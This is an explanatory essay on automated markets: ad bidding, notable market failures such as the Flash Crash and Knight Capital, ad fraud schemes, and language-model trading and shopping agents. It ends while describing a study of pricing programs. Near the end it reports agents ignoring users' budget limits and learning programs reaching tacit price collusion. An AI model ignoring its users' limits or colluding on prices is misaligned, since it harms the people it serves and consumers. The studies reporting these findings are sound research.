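Ad bidding systems follow written rules, but they also learn from data, as newer AI does. The minimum price is a rule, and so is the car maker's instruction to stop after five showings to the same person. The most important number in the bid, the 0.2% chance of a click, comes from machine learning.

A simple prediction model adds up weighted facts about the impression, as the trading firms' formula does, and then turns the total into a probability:

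score = −7.4 + 1.2 (has visited the car maker's site) + 0.3 (it is evening) − 0.3 (the banner is small)

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If all three facts are true, the score is −6.2 and the chance is about 0.2%. For a visitor who has never been to the car maker's site, the score falls to −7.4 and the chance to 0.06%. The impression is worth about $1.22 per thousand, less than the publisher's minimum of $1.50, so the program doesn't bid. The weights again come from past data, here a record of earlier ads and whether people clicked on them. Models in commercial use can have millions of weights, and many are neural networks, which are much harder to interpret than this formula.

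These methods date back to at least 2014, when *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* gave researchers what it presented as the first large record of real auctions, so that they could compare their methods for predicting clicks and choosing bids. A platform sees clicks only on impressions it has won, a weakness that more computing power does not fix. If it wrongly decides that some group of people never clicks, it stops buying ads for them and gets no evidence of its mistake, unless it buys some just to learn from the results.

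In the car maker's campaign, a person still chose to favour people who had visited its website. Google's Performance Max, open to all advertisers since 2021, automates much of that choice. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and a stock of text, pictures and video. Google's software decides which people to reach, how much to bid, which combination of words and pictures to show, and whether to show it in search results, on YouTube, in Gmail or elsewhere. Advertisers can suggest an audience, but the software may also show ads to people outside it. Software therefore handles most of the strategy as well as the execution, without a language-model agent placing the bids.

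Advertisers began automating the ads themselves some time ago. McStay describes how EA Sports and Google varied the text, image and background of mobile ads for the video game *Madden NFL 15* to match what was happening in the game. He also noted in 2017 that people still had to enter a campaign's objectives and budget, which remains true of Performance Max. Someone at the car maker decides how much to spend and what to sell. The company can also rule out certain placements, change the material, or stop the campaign.

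The car maker's most important choice is probably what to count as success. If it tells the software to maximise brochure downloads, the software will look for people who download brochures, including those who will never buy a car, and ad fraud can inflate the count further. The software can't correct a badly chosen goal, and a manager who relies on the campaign's own statistics may take a long time to notice the mistake. With Performance Max, those statistics come largely from the company that sold the ads.

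### How large the market is

The most detailed count of US spending is IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026). PwC compiles it from public accounts and figures that companies submit, without auditing either. Its categories add up to $294.6 billion, the total given in PPC Land's *US digital ad revenue hits $294.6B in 2025* (2026).

| US digital advertising, 2025 | Revenue | Share of total |
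|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, excluding search | $162.4 billion | 55% |
| Search | $114.2 billion | 39% |
| Other placements | $18.0 billion | 6% |

Programmatic revenue grew by 20.5% in a year, and in 2021 it was only $99.0 billion. Software now handles about 90% of online advertising revenue outside search.

The 55% figure understates automated buying because it excludes search ads, which IAB and PwC count separately. Search ads are also automated. Advertisers bid for words that people type into a search engine, and software decides which ads to show. Including search raises the automated share to about 94%. As a measure of real-time bidding, however, 55% is too high.

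That figure is too high for real-time bidding because IAB and PwC's definition of programmatic also covers fixed-price deals, ad networks and companies' self-service systems for selling their own space. When the car maker buys an ad on Instagram, Meta's software typically runs the auction, estimates the chance of a click and places the bid, and no exchange sends a bid request to competing buying platforms. Google's sales on YouTube and Amazon's sales on its shopping pages work in much the same way. These auctions are automated too, but the company that owns the market also sells the space and runs the bidding software.

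IAB and PwC do not publish figures for individual companies, though they report that the ten largest took 84.1% of all revenue. It is still possible to estimate a rough upper limit for real-time bidding. Social media advertising came to $117.7 billion, and social networks sell nearly all their space through their own systems. Even if all $18.0 billion of non-programmatic placements were on social media, $99.7 billion of social advertising would still count as "programmatic". That leaves at most about $63 billion of programmatic advertising outside social media, including fixed-price deals and much of what Google and Amazon sell on their own sites. Real-time bidding across the wider web and in apps is therefore probably less than about a fifth of US digital advertising.

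Ad auctions stand out more for the number of messages they generate than for the money involved, but most bid requests do not end in a sale. PPC Land reports that PubMatic alone processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day. PubMatic (2026) reports 337 trillion "impressions processed" in 2025, or about 0.9 trillion a day. The figures may differ because an exchange sends several requests for the same impression, one to each buying platform it invites.

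Even the smaller figure can't be a count of ads sold. At only $1 per thousand, 337 trillion impressions would cost $337 billion, more than all US spending on digital advertising. PubMatic's revenue for the year was about $280 million.

The buying side shows a similar gap. The Trade Desk, a large independent buying platform, processes 20 million ad opportunities a second, according to PPC Land's *Trade Desk posts $2.9B in 2025 revenue but growth slows to 18%*. That is about 1.7 trillion a day. The Trade Desk reports that $13.4 billion of spending went through its platform in 2025. If all of that had bought impressions at $4 per thousand, the company would have bought about one in every 190 it considered. Adding its count of opportunities to PubMatic's could count the same impression more than once, because an impression can pass through both companies and can reach a buying platform through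 several exchanges.

Much less money is spent on programmatic advertising than on share trading. A market maker trading $10 billion a day, like the one in the earlier example, would take a little over 16 trading days to match a year's spending on US programmatic advertising. But unlike the market maker, which resells its shares, the car maker can't resell an impression after someone has seen it.

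## How automated markets have failed and what stopped the failures

On 6 May 2010 an execution program like the pension fund's sold much faster than buyers were willing to buy. US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what traders call the Flash Crash. It is the best documented of four sudden failures in automated markets.

| Failure | Trigger | Duration | Loss | What ended it |
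|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | A large automated sale of index futures in a nervous market | About 35 minutes | No agreed total | A five-second pause in futures trading, then the return of buyers |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | New code missing from one server | 45 minutes | More than $460 million | Knight stopped sending orders |
| US Treasury market, 15 October 2014 | None found | 12 minutes | No agreed total | The return of sellers, without a halt |
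| Crypto exchanges, 10 October 2025 | A tariff announcement, in a market full of borrowed money | Worst within a few hours | Over $19 billion of positions closed by force, which is more than customers lost | Forced selling ran its course |

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The standard account of the 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Its summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

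By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about Greek government debt had pulled the Dow down about 2.5%. Bids in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same company had combined several programs with orders entered by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

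High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300, close to their usual maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they therefore sold about 2,000 of them. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume. The fund company's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast firms then doubled the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program would sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived.

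The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Traders who bought the cheap futures sold shares at the same time to lock in the difference, which pushed share prices down too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Outstanding buy orders for the E-mini dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

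At 2:45:28 an automatic CME safeguard paused trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would push the price outside a preset range. Traders could add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until an auction set a new starting price. The price then steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it made more than half of its sales while prices were recovering. The size of the order alone therefore can't explain the crash. The market could absorb the remaining contracts once enough buyers were willing to hold them.

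In a separate crisis, some individual shares were left with almost no buyers because many market makers' systems stopped trading at about the same time. The firms had programmed them to stop after a large price move, a precaution that was reasonable for each firm on its own. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

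Market makers had to keep quoting prices, and some did so with token quotes that they never expected anyone to accept, such as a bid of one cent. That afternoon people's sell orders reached those bids. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, some at a cent and some at $100,000. But over 98% of the shares traded stayed within 10% of the 2:40 price, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade that was at least 60% off, which did not help investors who had sold at half price.

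### What the trading records show

The best evidence on the fast firms comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2017). They had data on every regular daytime E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with identifiers for more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little. On average, such an account's closing position could be at most 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings could stray only slightly from that level during the day. They classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so a change in behaviour on the day itself could not move an account out of its group.

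The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with the market makers, they never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of the fund company's order. Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether either group had changed its behaviour, using second-by-second data and an equation of this form:

change in holdings = constant + *a* × (previous change) + *b* × (previous holdings) + weighted price changes, now and over the last 20 seconds

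The weights show how a group's buying and selling moved with the price. That relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before for the high-frequency accounts, but it changed for the slower market makers.

The high-frequency firms evidently did not panic, but the positions they normally hold are too small to absorb much of a 75,000-contract sale. *The Flash Crash*, an earlier draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published abstract reports only that their trading pattern did not change. Both can be true, because a pattern that is harmless on a calm day can make a fall in prices worse. The data cover only completed trades, so they can't show how many bids the firms withdrew.

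The cause is still disputed. CME Group (2010) reported within days that it had found no erroneous futures trading and none that had contributed to the sharp fall in share prices, but the regulators' staff later said the trigger was in CME's own market. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund company's program never placed orders that could trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that about half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

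In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His false sell orders may have put off buyers in an already thin market. But he had used the same method on many other days without a crash, so he is unlikely to have been the main cause. These explanations could all be partly true, and none of them rules out the feedback between volume and selling.

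### Knight Capital's missing code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm's failure began with an installation error. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that split up customers' orders, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed purchases and sales, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was finished.

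On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees could see a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working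 correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

The failure ended when Knight stopped sending orders. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight bore the loss. It merged with a rival the next year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in the agency's first case under its market access rule.

### Twelve minutes in US government debt

US Treasury securities are the government's tradable debt. Their yield, the annual return to a buyer, falls when their price rises. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year security fell from 2.02% at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86% six minutes later, then rose back to 1.99% by 9:45. Only three days since 1998 had had a wider range of yields, and there was major policy news on each of them. The main news on the morning of 15 October was a slightly weak report on retail sales, released an hour before the yield fell.

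For the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), staff from five US agencies obtained records from the main trading platforms. They found no single cause for that day's price move. No unusually large trade could explain it, and no group of firms had greatly changed its holdings. But bids and offers were already scarce before 9:33, and over the next 12 minutes the amount on offer in the ten-year security was about a fifth of normal.

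Firms that trade almost entirely by program made up over 70% of trading in the ten-year security on the main platform while prices were rising. Some programs kept offering to buy and sell small amounts with a narrow gap between the two prices, which is probably why trading never stopped. Others bought as the price rose, which pushed it higher. Banks set much wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, and at times offered nothing for sale.

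Prices stopped rising and turned at about 9:39, without a trading halt. Futures traders could see only the ten price levels on each side of the best bid and offer. As the price of the 30-year futures contract rose, some large sell orders waiting at higher prices came into view. The price began to fall at about the same moment, although most of those orders never traded. No one had to cancel any trades on these platforms, and the platforms for the securities themselves had no circuit breakers, which are rules that pause trading after a large move. So a market can recover without a pause, and some of the 2010 recovery credited to CME's five-second pause may have been due to buyers who were about to return anyway.

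The staff also raised the possibility that automated trading may make markets cheaper to use on most days but cause rare, severe disruptions. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015), from the New York Fed, repeats this possibility without settling whether it is true.

### Forced sales on crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges let customers trade with large amounts of borrowed money. Someone with $1,000 might hold $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin shortly before that point without asking the customer. The sale lowers the price a little, which may trigger the sale of another customer's bitcoin.

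On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. CoinGlass, a crypto market data company, counted more than $19 billion of positions that exchanges closed by force within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. At the worst point, Bitcoin had lost more than a tenth of its value and some smaller coins well over half. The $19 billion measures the full size of the positions rather than what customers lost, so the $10,000 position in the example would count in full even though its owner lost $1,000. The true total may be higher, since some exchanges publish only part of their forced sales.

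Crypto exchanges have no shared trading halt. The selling faded once the most heavily indebted positions were gone and buyers came back. Some exchanges also used a last resort called auto-deleveraging, in which software closes other customers' winning positions because the losers can no longer pay. Traders who had correctly bet on falling prices could lose their positions this way. Binance, the largest exchange, had valued some customers' collateral at the prices on its own market, where that collateral had fallen much further than elsewhere. Some customers lost positions as a result, and Binance later paid about $283 million to customers who held the affected collateral.

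### Halts, price bands and kill switches

The US stock market had circuit breakers in 2010, but their thresholds were so high that the Flash Crash did not trigger them. Under rules in force since 2013, trading in all US stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

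On 6 May 2010 the main indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6%, so a 7% threshold would have stopped trading at around 2:45 p.m. A 15-minute halt would then have lasted until about 3:00, by which time most prices had in fact recovered. A long halt gives people time to find out what has happened, but it also delays trades that could have gone ahead safely.

Within weeks of the Flash Crash, regulators began testing a five-minute trading pause for any large company's share that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced this with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, so a $50 share can no longer sell for one cent. The band is normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most other shares priced above $3. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds,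 trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Price bands can also disrupt trading. On the morning of 24 August 2015, falling prices set off nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's but represent a basket of investments. With so many prices missing, market makers struggled to value the funds, and some became less willing to trade them.

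A price band would not have saved Knight. The SEC found that in 37 of 154 stocks, the price moved more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Most of the faulty orders moved prices less than that. Stopping such orders requires checking what each firm sends, which is the purpose of the SEC's market access rule of 2010. Before orders reach the market, a broker must block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight was already subject to the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012.

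Since 2018, European rules have required firms that use algorithmic trading to have a kill function, which can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once on any or all trading venues. Venues must have one too. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself, after which the system switches off until a designated person turns it back on. Of these safeguards, the repeat limit fits Knight's fault best, because a kill function helps only if somebody decides to use it, and Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes trying to work out which program was responsible.

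### Swings too fast for a person to see

These safeguards work over seconds or minutes. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors looked for faster crashes and spikes in US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted an event if a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, and by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day.

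Johnson and colleagues also found that the statistical pattern of these events changed as they became shorter than about a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice a problem and react. They argue that very fast programs have little time to use much information, so many follow similar strategies and trade in the same direction. The pattern fits that explanation, but it does not show which programs were trading, or why. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon instead blame market rules, especially a type of order that can sweep through one exchange's order book without a check for better prices elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues report that such events became more frequent as the 2008 financial crisis approached, but bank shares were volatile then for many other reasons.

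Halts do not solve this problem, because a 0.8% swing is well inside a 5% band and is over before the 15-second wait that precedes a pause. A narrower band might stop such a swing, but it would also interrupt ordinary trading many times a day. The only safeguards that act quickly enough are checks in the trading software, such as the limits in the market access rule. People set these limits in advance and can change them later, but they can't step in during the event.

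It is less clear how much harm the swings do. If the pension fund's program sells 300 shares at $50 during a 0.8% dip, the fund loses $120, which is too little to justify halting a national market. The swings would matter more if they often grew into something like the Flash Crash, but Johnson and colleagues do not show that they do.

### Ad fraud can run for years

The best-known failures in automated advertising are frauds that did not visibly disrupt the market. In a scheme called Methbot, a group led by Aleksandr Zhukov rented servers in data centres and programmed them to behave like people watching video ads. A server opened an almost empty page, labelled it with the address of a well-known website, and requested an ad. Advertisers' programs bid as they would for any visitor. The server then played the video, with simulated mouse movements and clicks, and the advertisers' money passed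 through the usual intermediaries to the group.

US prosecutors dated the scheme from September 2014 to December 2016, when the security company White Ops exposed it and published the internet addresses it used. A related scheme, 3ve, ran from December 2015 to October 2018. It used about 1.7 million computers infected with malicious software, many of them in homes, so a list of data centre addresses was little use against them. The FBI, Google, White Ops and other companies had to work together to shut the scheme down.

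The amounts are uncertain. White Ops estimated that Methbot was taking $3–5 million a day, whereas prosecutors said that advertisers paid more than $7 million over the whole scheme. At White Ops's rate, Methbot would have taken $7 million in about two days. The prosecutors' figure is probably the safer minimum, because White Ops multiplied its estimate of fake views by typical ad prices and also sells fraud detection. For 3ve, prosecutors gave a figure of more than $29 million, or about $28,000 a day, an amount Knight lost in less than a fifth of a second.

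But the known schemes don't include fraud that nobody has detected. Estimates of total ad fraud range from several billion dollars a year to more than $80 billion, and many come from companies that sell protection against it.

Fraud of this kind can last because each part of the market appears to work. The auctions close on time, the winning bidder pays and the ad plays. A fake view costs an advertiser perhaps a cent and is recorded in the campaign's statistics as a completed video. Intermediaries often take a share of the spending, so they earn money from a fake view until somebody demands a refund.

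In 2017 IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. If buyers check the file, it becomes much harder to sell ad space on an empty page as if it were a newspaper's. But buyers can't use the file to check whether a visitor to the real newspaper's site is a person.

### Why sudden failures were easier to repair

When a share that was worth $50 a few minutes earlier trades at one cent, everyone can see that something is wrong, and people who know roughly what it is worth have a reason to buy it. This probably did more for the recovery in 2010 than any rule, and something similar happened in Treasuries. The car maker has no earlier price that could reveal a fake visitor. It would have to compare its ad records with something outside the ad market, such as visits to its showrooms.

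It also helped that all E-mini trading took place at one venue, so CME could stop it with one pause. Shares trade on many exchanges, so pausing them everywhere required a common rule. Crypto trading in 2025 had neither a single venue nor a common rule. Ad space can pass through several exchanges and resellers before it reaches a buyer, and no one along the way can halt the whole market.

Investigators also need a common clock to tell which order came first. In 2010 the regulators' staff complained about inconsistent data and time lags between markets. European rules now require high-frequency firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time. Ad companies record times too, but when nothing breaks, investigators have no obvious point in the records at which to start looking.

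Account identifiers let the agencies reconstruct who had traded, even though the public order book is anonymous. They identified Knight quickly but took almost five years to charge Sarao, whose orders were in the records all along. In Methbot, the bid request named a real publisher that had nothing to do with the sale.

Exchanges could cancel the worst share trades of 2010 before money and shares changed hands, because settlement then took three business days. Cancelling them repaired some of the harm, but prices had already returned to normal by then. Advertisers can sometimes get refunds or credits for fake views, but they first have to prove which views were fake, possibly years after the campaign ended.

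Halts and kill switches need a trigger, such as a 7% market fall or a breached limit. The ad-fraud schemes Methbot and 3ve produced no such trigger, and both ended only after outside investigators questioned whether the audience was real.

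## What a language-model agent can do that older trading and bidding programs cannot

When Methbot offered an empty page under a newspaper's name, an advertiser's bidding program had no way to check with the newspaper. A language-model agent with an email account could have written to the newspaper, though it might also have acted on a forged reply. The table compares such an agent with a trading program and a learned ad bidder.

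| | Trading program | Learned ad bidder | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range of actions** | Send, change or cancel an order | Name a price and an ad, or decline | Anything its tools allow, such as trading, writing code or emailing a supplier |
| **Form of input** | Order-book messages and other numbers | Fields in a bid request, records of past clicks | The same data, plus news, contracts and messages in ordinary language |
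| **Writing its own strategy** | People choose the signals, and data often set the weights | Data set the predictions, and people set the goal and some rules | Can draft a whole method, in words or code, from a stated goal |
| **Bargaining** | Price and quantity | Price | Any term that words can express |
| **Moving to another market** | New code, data and connections | New training data | New instructions and tools, often without retraining |
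| **Speed and cost per decision** | Down to a millionth of a second, at almost no cost | Within about 100 milliseconds, at almost no cost | Usually seconds or longer, for anything from a fraction of a cent to about 50 cents |

The last column assumes the agent has a wide range of tools. An agent whose only tools are "buy" and "sell" can do less than an ordinary trading program.

### How much the fixed message format explains

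Older programs act through messages with a fixed format, which limits the kinds of harm they can do. For example, a program that can only submit prices can't sign a lease. The evidence that the format also makes these programs predictable is weak. Knight Capital's faulty server sent orders in the usual format, and they still cost the firm more than $460 million. In the pricing experiments described below, programs that could choose from only 15 prices learned strategies that nobody had programmed.

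Language-model agents with equally limited choices provide another test. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of trading agents run by their own firm, DX Research Group. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 customers gave agents real cryptocurrency to trade for 21 days in February and March 2026. About every five minutes, each agent could buy, sell or do nothing in a market of 12 tokens.

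The group also took recorded situations from its trading systems and gave each one to a model three times, requiring it to pick a trade. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in 90–95%. A weighted-sum formula like those in high-frequency trading always gives the same answer for the same numbers. Part of the models' variation came from a randomness setting that operators can turn down, and the changed choices did no worse on average. Still, limiting a program to a narrow set of options doesn't make its choices repeatable. The fixed format explains why older programs stay within one kind of activity, but their predictability within that activity comes mostly from simple, stable rules.

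### Strategies in words

A language-model agent can start from a goal such as "sell more of the new model" and write its own plan. It is less clear how much that plan determines what the agent does. DX's second fleet, DXAP, traded cryptocurrency contracts from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Customers described a strategy in ordinary language and set sliders for risk, trading frequency and other settings.

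Barton and colleagues found that the sliders and the screen layout shaped the agents' behaviour more than the text did. The agents typically took positions worth five times the money behind them. That figure changed with the risk slider but was the same in calm and volatile markets, even though the most volatile group of trades was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. The agents also saw a list of the three coins that had risen most, and they bought the third coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar state but not listed.

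These are one firm's products, and a better agent might depend less on its surroundings. But the result indicates that people have more influence over strategy than the phrase "writes its own strategy" suggests, since somebody at DX decided that the list would show three coins.

### Bargaining over terms nobody listed in advance

Software could shop and negotiate before language models existed. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) describes two MIT projects from 2000–2002 in which a shopper set preferences for price, warranty and the seller's reputation. The system then negotiated with sellers, and the shopper confirmed the deal. A later art project gave a bot $100 a week to spend on anonymous online black markets, where its purchases included ecstasy pills.

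A language model can also bargain over terms that nobody defined in advance and that an ordinary bid has no field for. For example, the car maker's agent could offer the recipe site a higher price if the site kept rival car ads off the page and refunded any fake views.

*Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to see how well agents do this. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave each customer an agent with a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. Other agents represented the businesses. The agents could search, send text messages, propose an order, pay and receive messages. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They scored a purchase as

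customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose an order is worth $24 to a customer and costs $12. The customer gains $12 if the restaurant has live music and loses $12 if it doesn't.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers. With a more realistic search tool, the commercial models still did better than buying the cheapest matching menu without checking for live music. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

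The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model, they chose it 60–100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real shopping agents behaved this way, restaurants would have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, much as trading firms spent it on microwave links. An ad exchange avoids this problem by collecting bids until a deadline, and a market for agents could do the same. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to take the first offer, so the exact percentages matter less than the type of mistake.

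Bargaining also rewards the side with the better model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in 9,840 negotiations between language models, more capable models bargained more efficiently and reliably. With weaker models, firms need an automatic check that each deal is profitable. In consumer bargaining, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that people with weaker agents lost significant sums to stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some agents in that study ignored their users' budget limits, and others failed to agree when a deal would have suited both sides.

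In share trading, firms with faster software already take money from slower ones. But anyone who accepts a posted offer of $50.01 pays that price, however poor their software. In a private negotiation, a weak agent may pay more than other agents do for the same thing, and its owner may never find out.

### Moving between markets

A program trained to predict clicks on car ads has learned nothing it can use to trade shares. A language model has general knowledge from its training text, so it can attempt both tasks. Bansal and colleagues used the same models to order meals and hire building contractors. The agents in *When Agents Trade* (2025) traded both shares and cryptocurrency. No model or agent did best across all of these assets, so an agent that can easily enter an unfamiliar market may still trade badly there.

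### What one decision costs

Model providers charge by the token. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written, and the car maker's agent reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each bid.

cost of a call = 1,000 × $0.000002 + 100 × $0.00001 = $0.002 + $0.001 = $0.003

At $3 per thousand, an impression also costs $0.003, so the model call costs as much as the ad. The car maker pays for the call even when it loses the auction. By the earlier rough estimate, The Trade Desk's clients bought about one in every 190 impressions on offer, so calling a model for every request would cost $0.57 for each ad bought, even if the ad cost only $0.004.

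A small model might cost a twentieth as much, and ordinary software could discard most requests before the model saw them.

| Set-up | Calls per ad bought | Cost of the calls | Compared with a $0.004 ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above, for every request | 190 | $0.57 | 143 times as much |
| The small model, for every request | 190 | $0.0285 | 7 times as much |
| The small model, after ordinary software has discarded most requests | 3 | $0.00045 | 11% |

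The last arrangement might be affordable, but the answer would still have to arrive within about 100 milliseconds.

Real trading agents tend to cost more than $0.003 a decision because they process more text. DX Terminal Pro used an average of about 9,300 tokens per decision, and only about one decision in 25 led to a transaction. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave three models 416 recorded trading situations. The cheapest model, Qwen3.7-Plus, cost $8.25 in total, or two cents a decision, while Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, or 49 cents a decision. The researchers found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions.

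The pension fund can easily afford a model call for every order, even at 49 cents each. Selling 200,000 shares in lots of 300 takes 667 orders, so the calls would cost about $327 on a sale worth $10 million. The fund's program, unlike a market maker's, can also wait a few seconds for each answer.

A slow model can still influence fast trading by writing the rules that a faster program follows. For the car maker, an hourly call that read 100,000 tokens of campaign results and wrote 5,000 tokens of new bidding rules would cost 25 cents, or $6 a day, from a budget of about £22,000. Ordinary software would still place the bids. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a similar arrangement for sellers. Once every 25 rounds, the model assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program drew prices from that list.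 This takes 96% fewer calls than using the model in every round.

For this reason, language models are more likely to take over strategy decisions than execution decisions in ad auctions and high-frequency trading, where existing programs already make execution decisions much more cheaply.

### Whether the agents trade well

Several groups have tested language models in live markets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models in the same software for 50 trading days between August and October 2025, so that differences in results would reflect the models. *When Agents Trade* reports that agents can make money in real time and often beat buying and holding.

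The longer record from DX is much less encouraging. On DX Terminal Pro, 16% of the agents finished with a profit and the typical agent lost about half its money. That contest charged 2.3% on every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token, so the losses are weak evidence about the model. DXAP is a fairer test. Over four days in August 2026, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human customers on the exchange that supplied its prices. The sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, but Barton and colleagues found no reliable advantage in any group of agents over the longer record either. The firm sells this kind of agent, so it had an incentive to report a better result.

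Luck probably explains some of the disagreement, since an agent with no skill can easily win a contest lasting a few weeks. When DX ran agents with identical instructions, their results differed by about $3,500. In one comparison, shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

A simple rule also closed positions better than DXAP's agents did. If software had sold automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the agents would have done better by an average of 0.39% per position, though they still would not have made a profit overall. A better agent may be possible, but these results give no reason to expect that language models will soon replace older trading programs by trading better.

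### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Two shops competing for customers will normally undercut each other. Both would earn more if they kept prices high, but each gains in the short run by cutting its own. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement, usually because each expects the other to punish a price cut.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can arrive at this by trial and error. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That gives 225 possible situations and 15 choices in each, so the program kept 3,375 scores. After each round it updated one of them:

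new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

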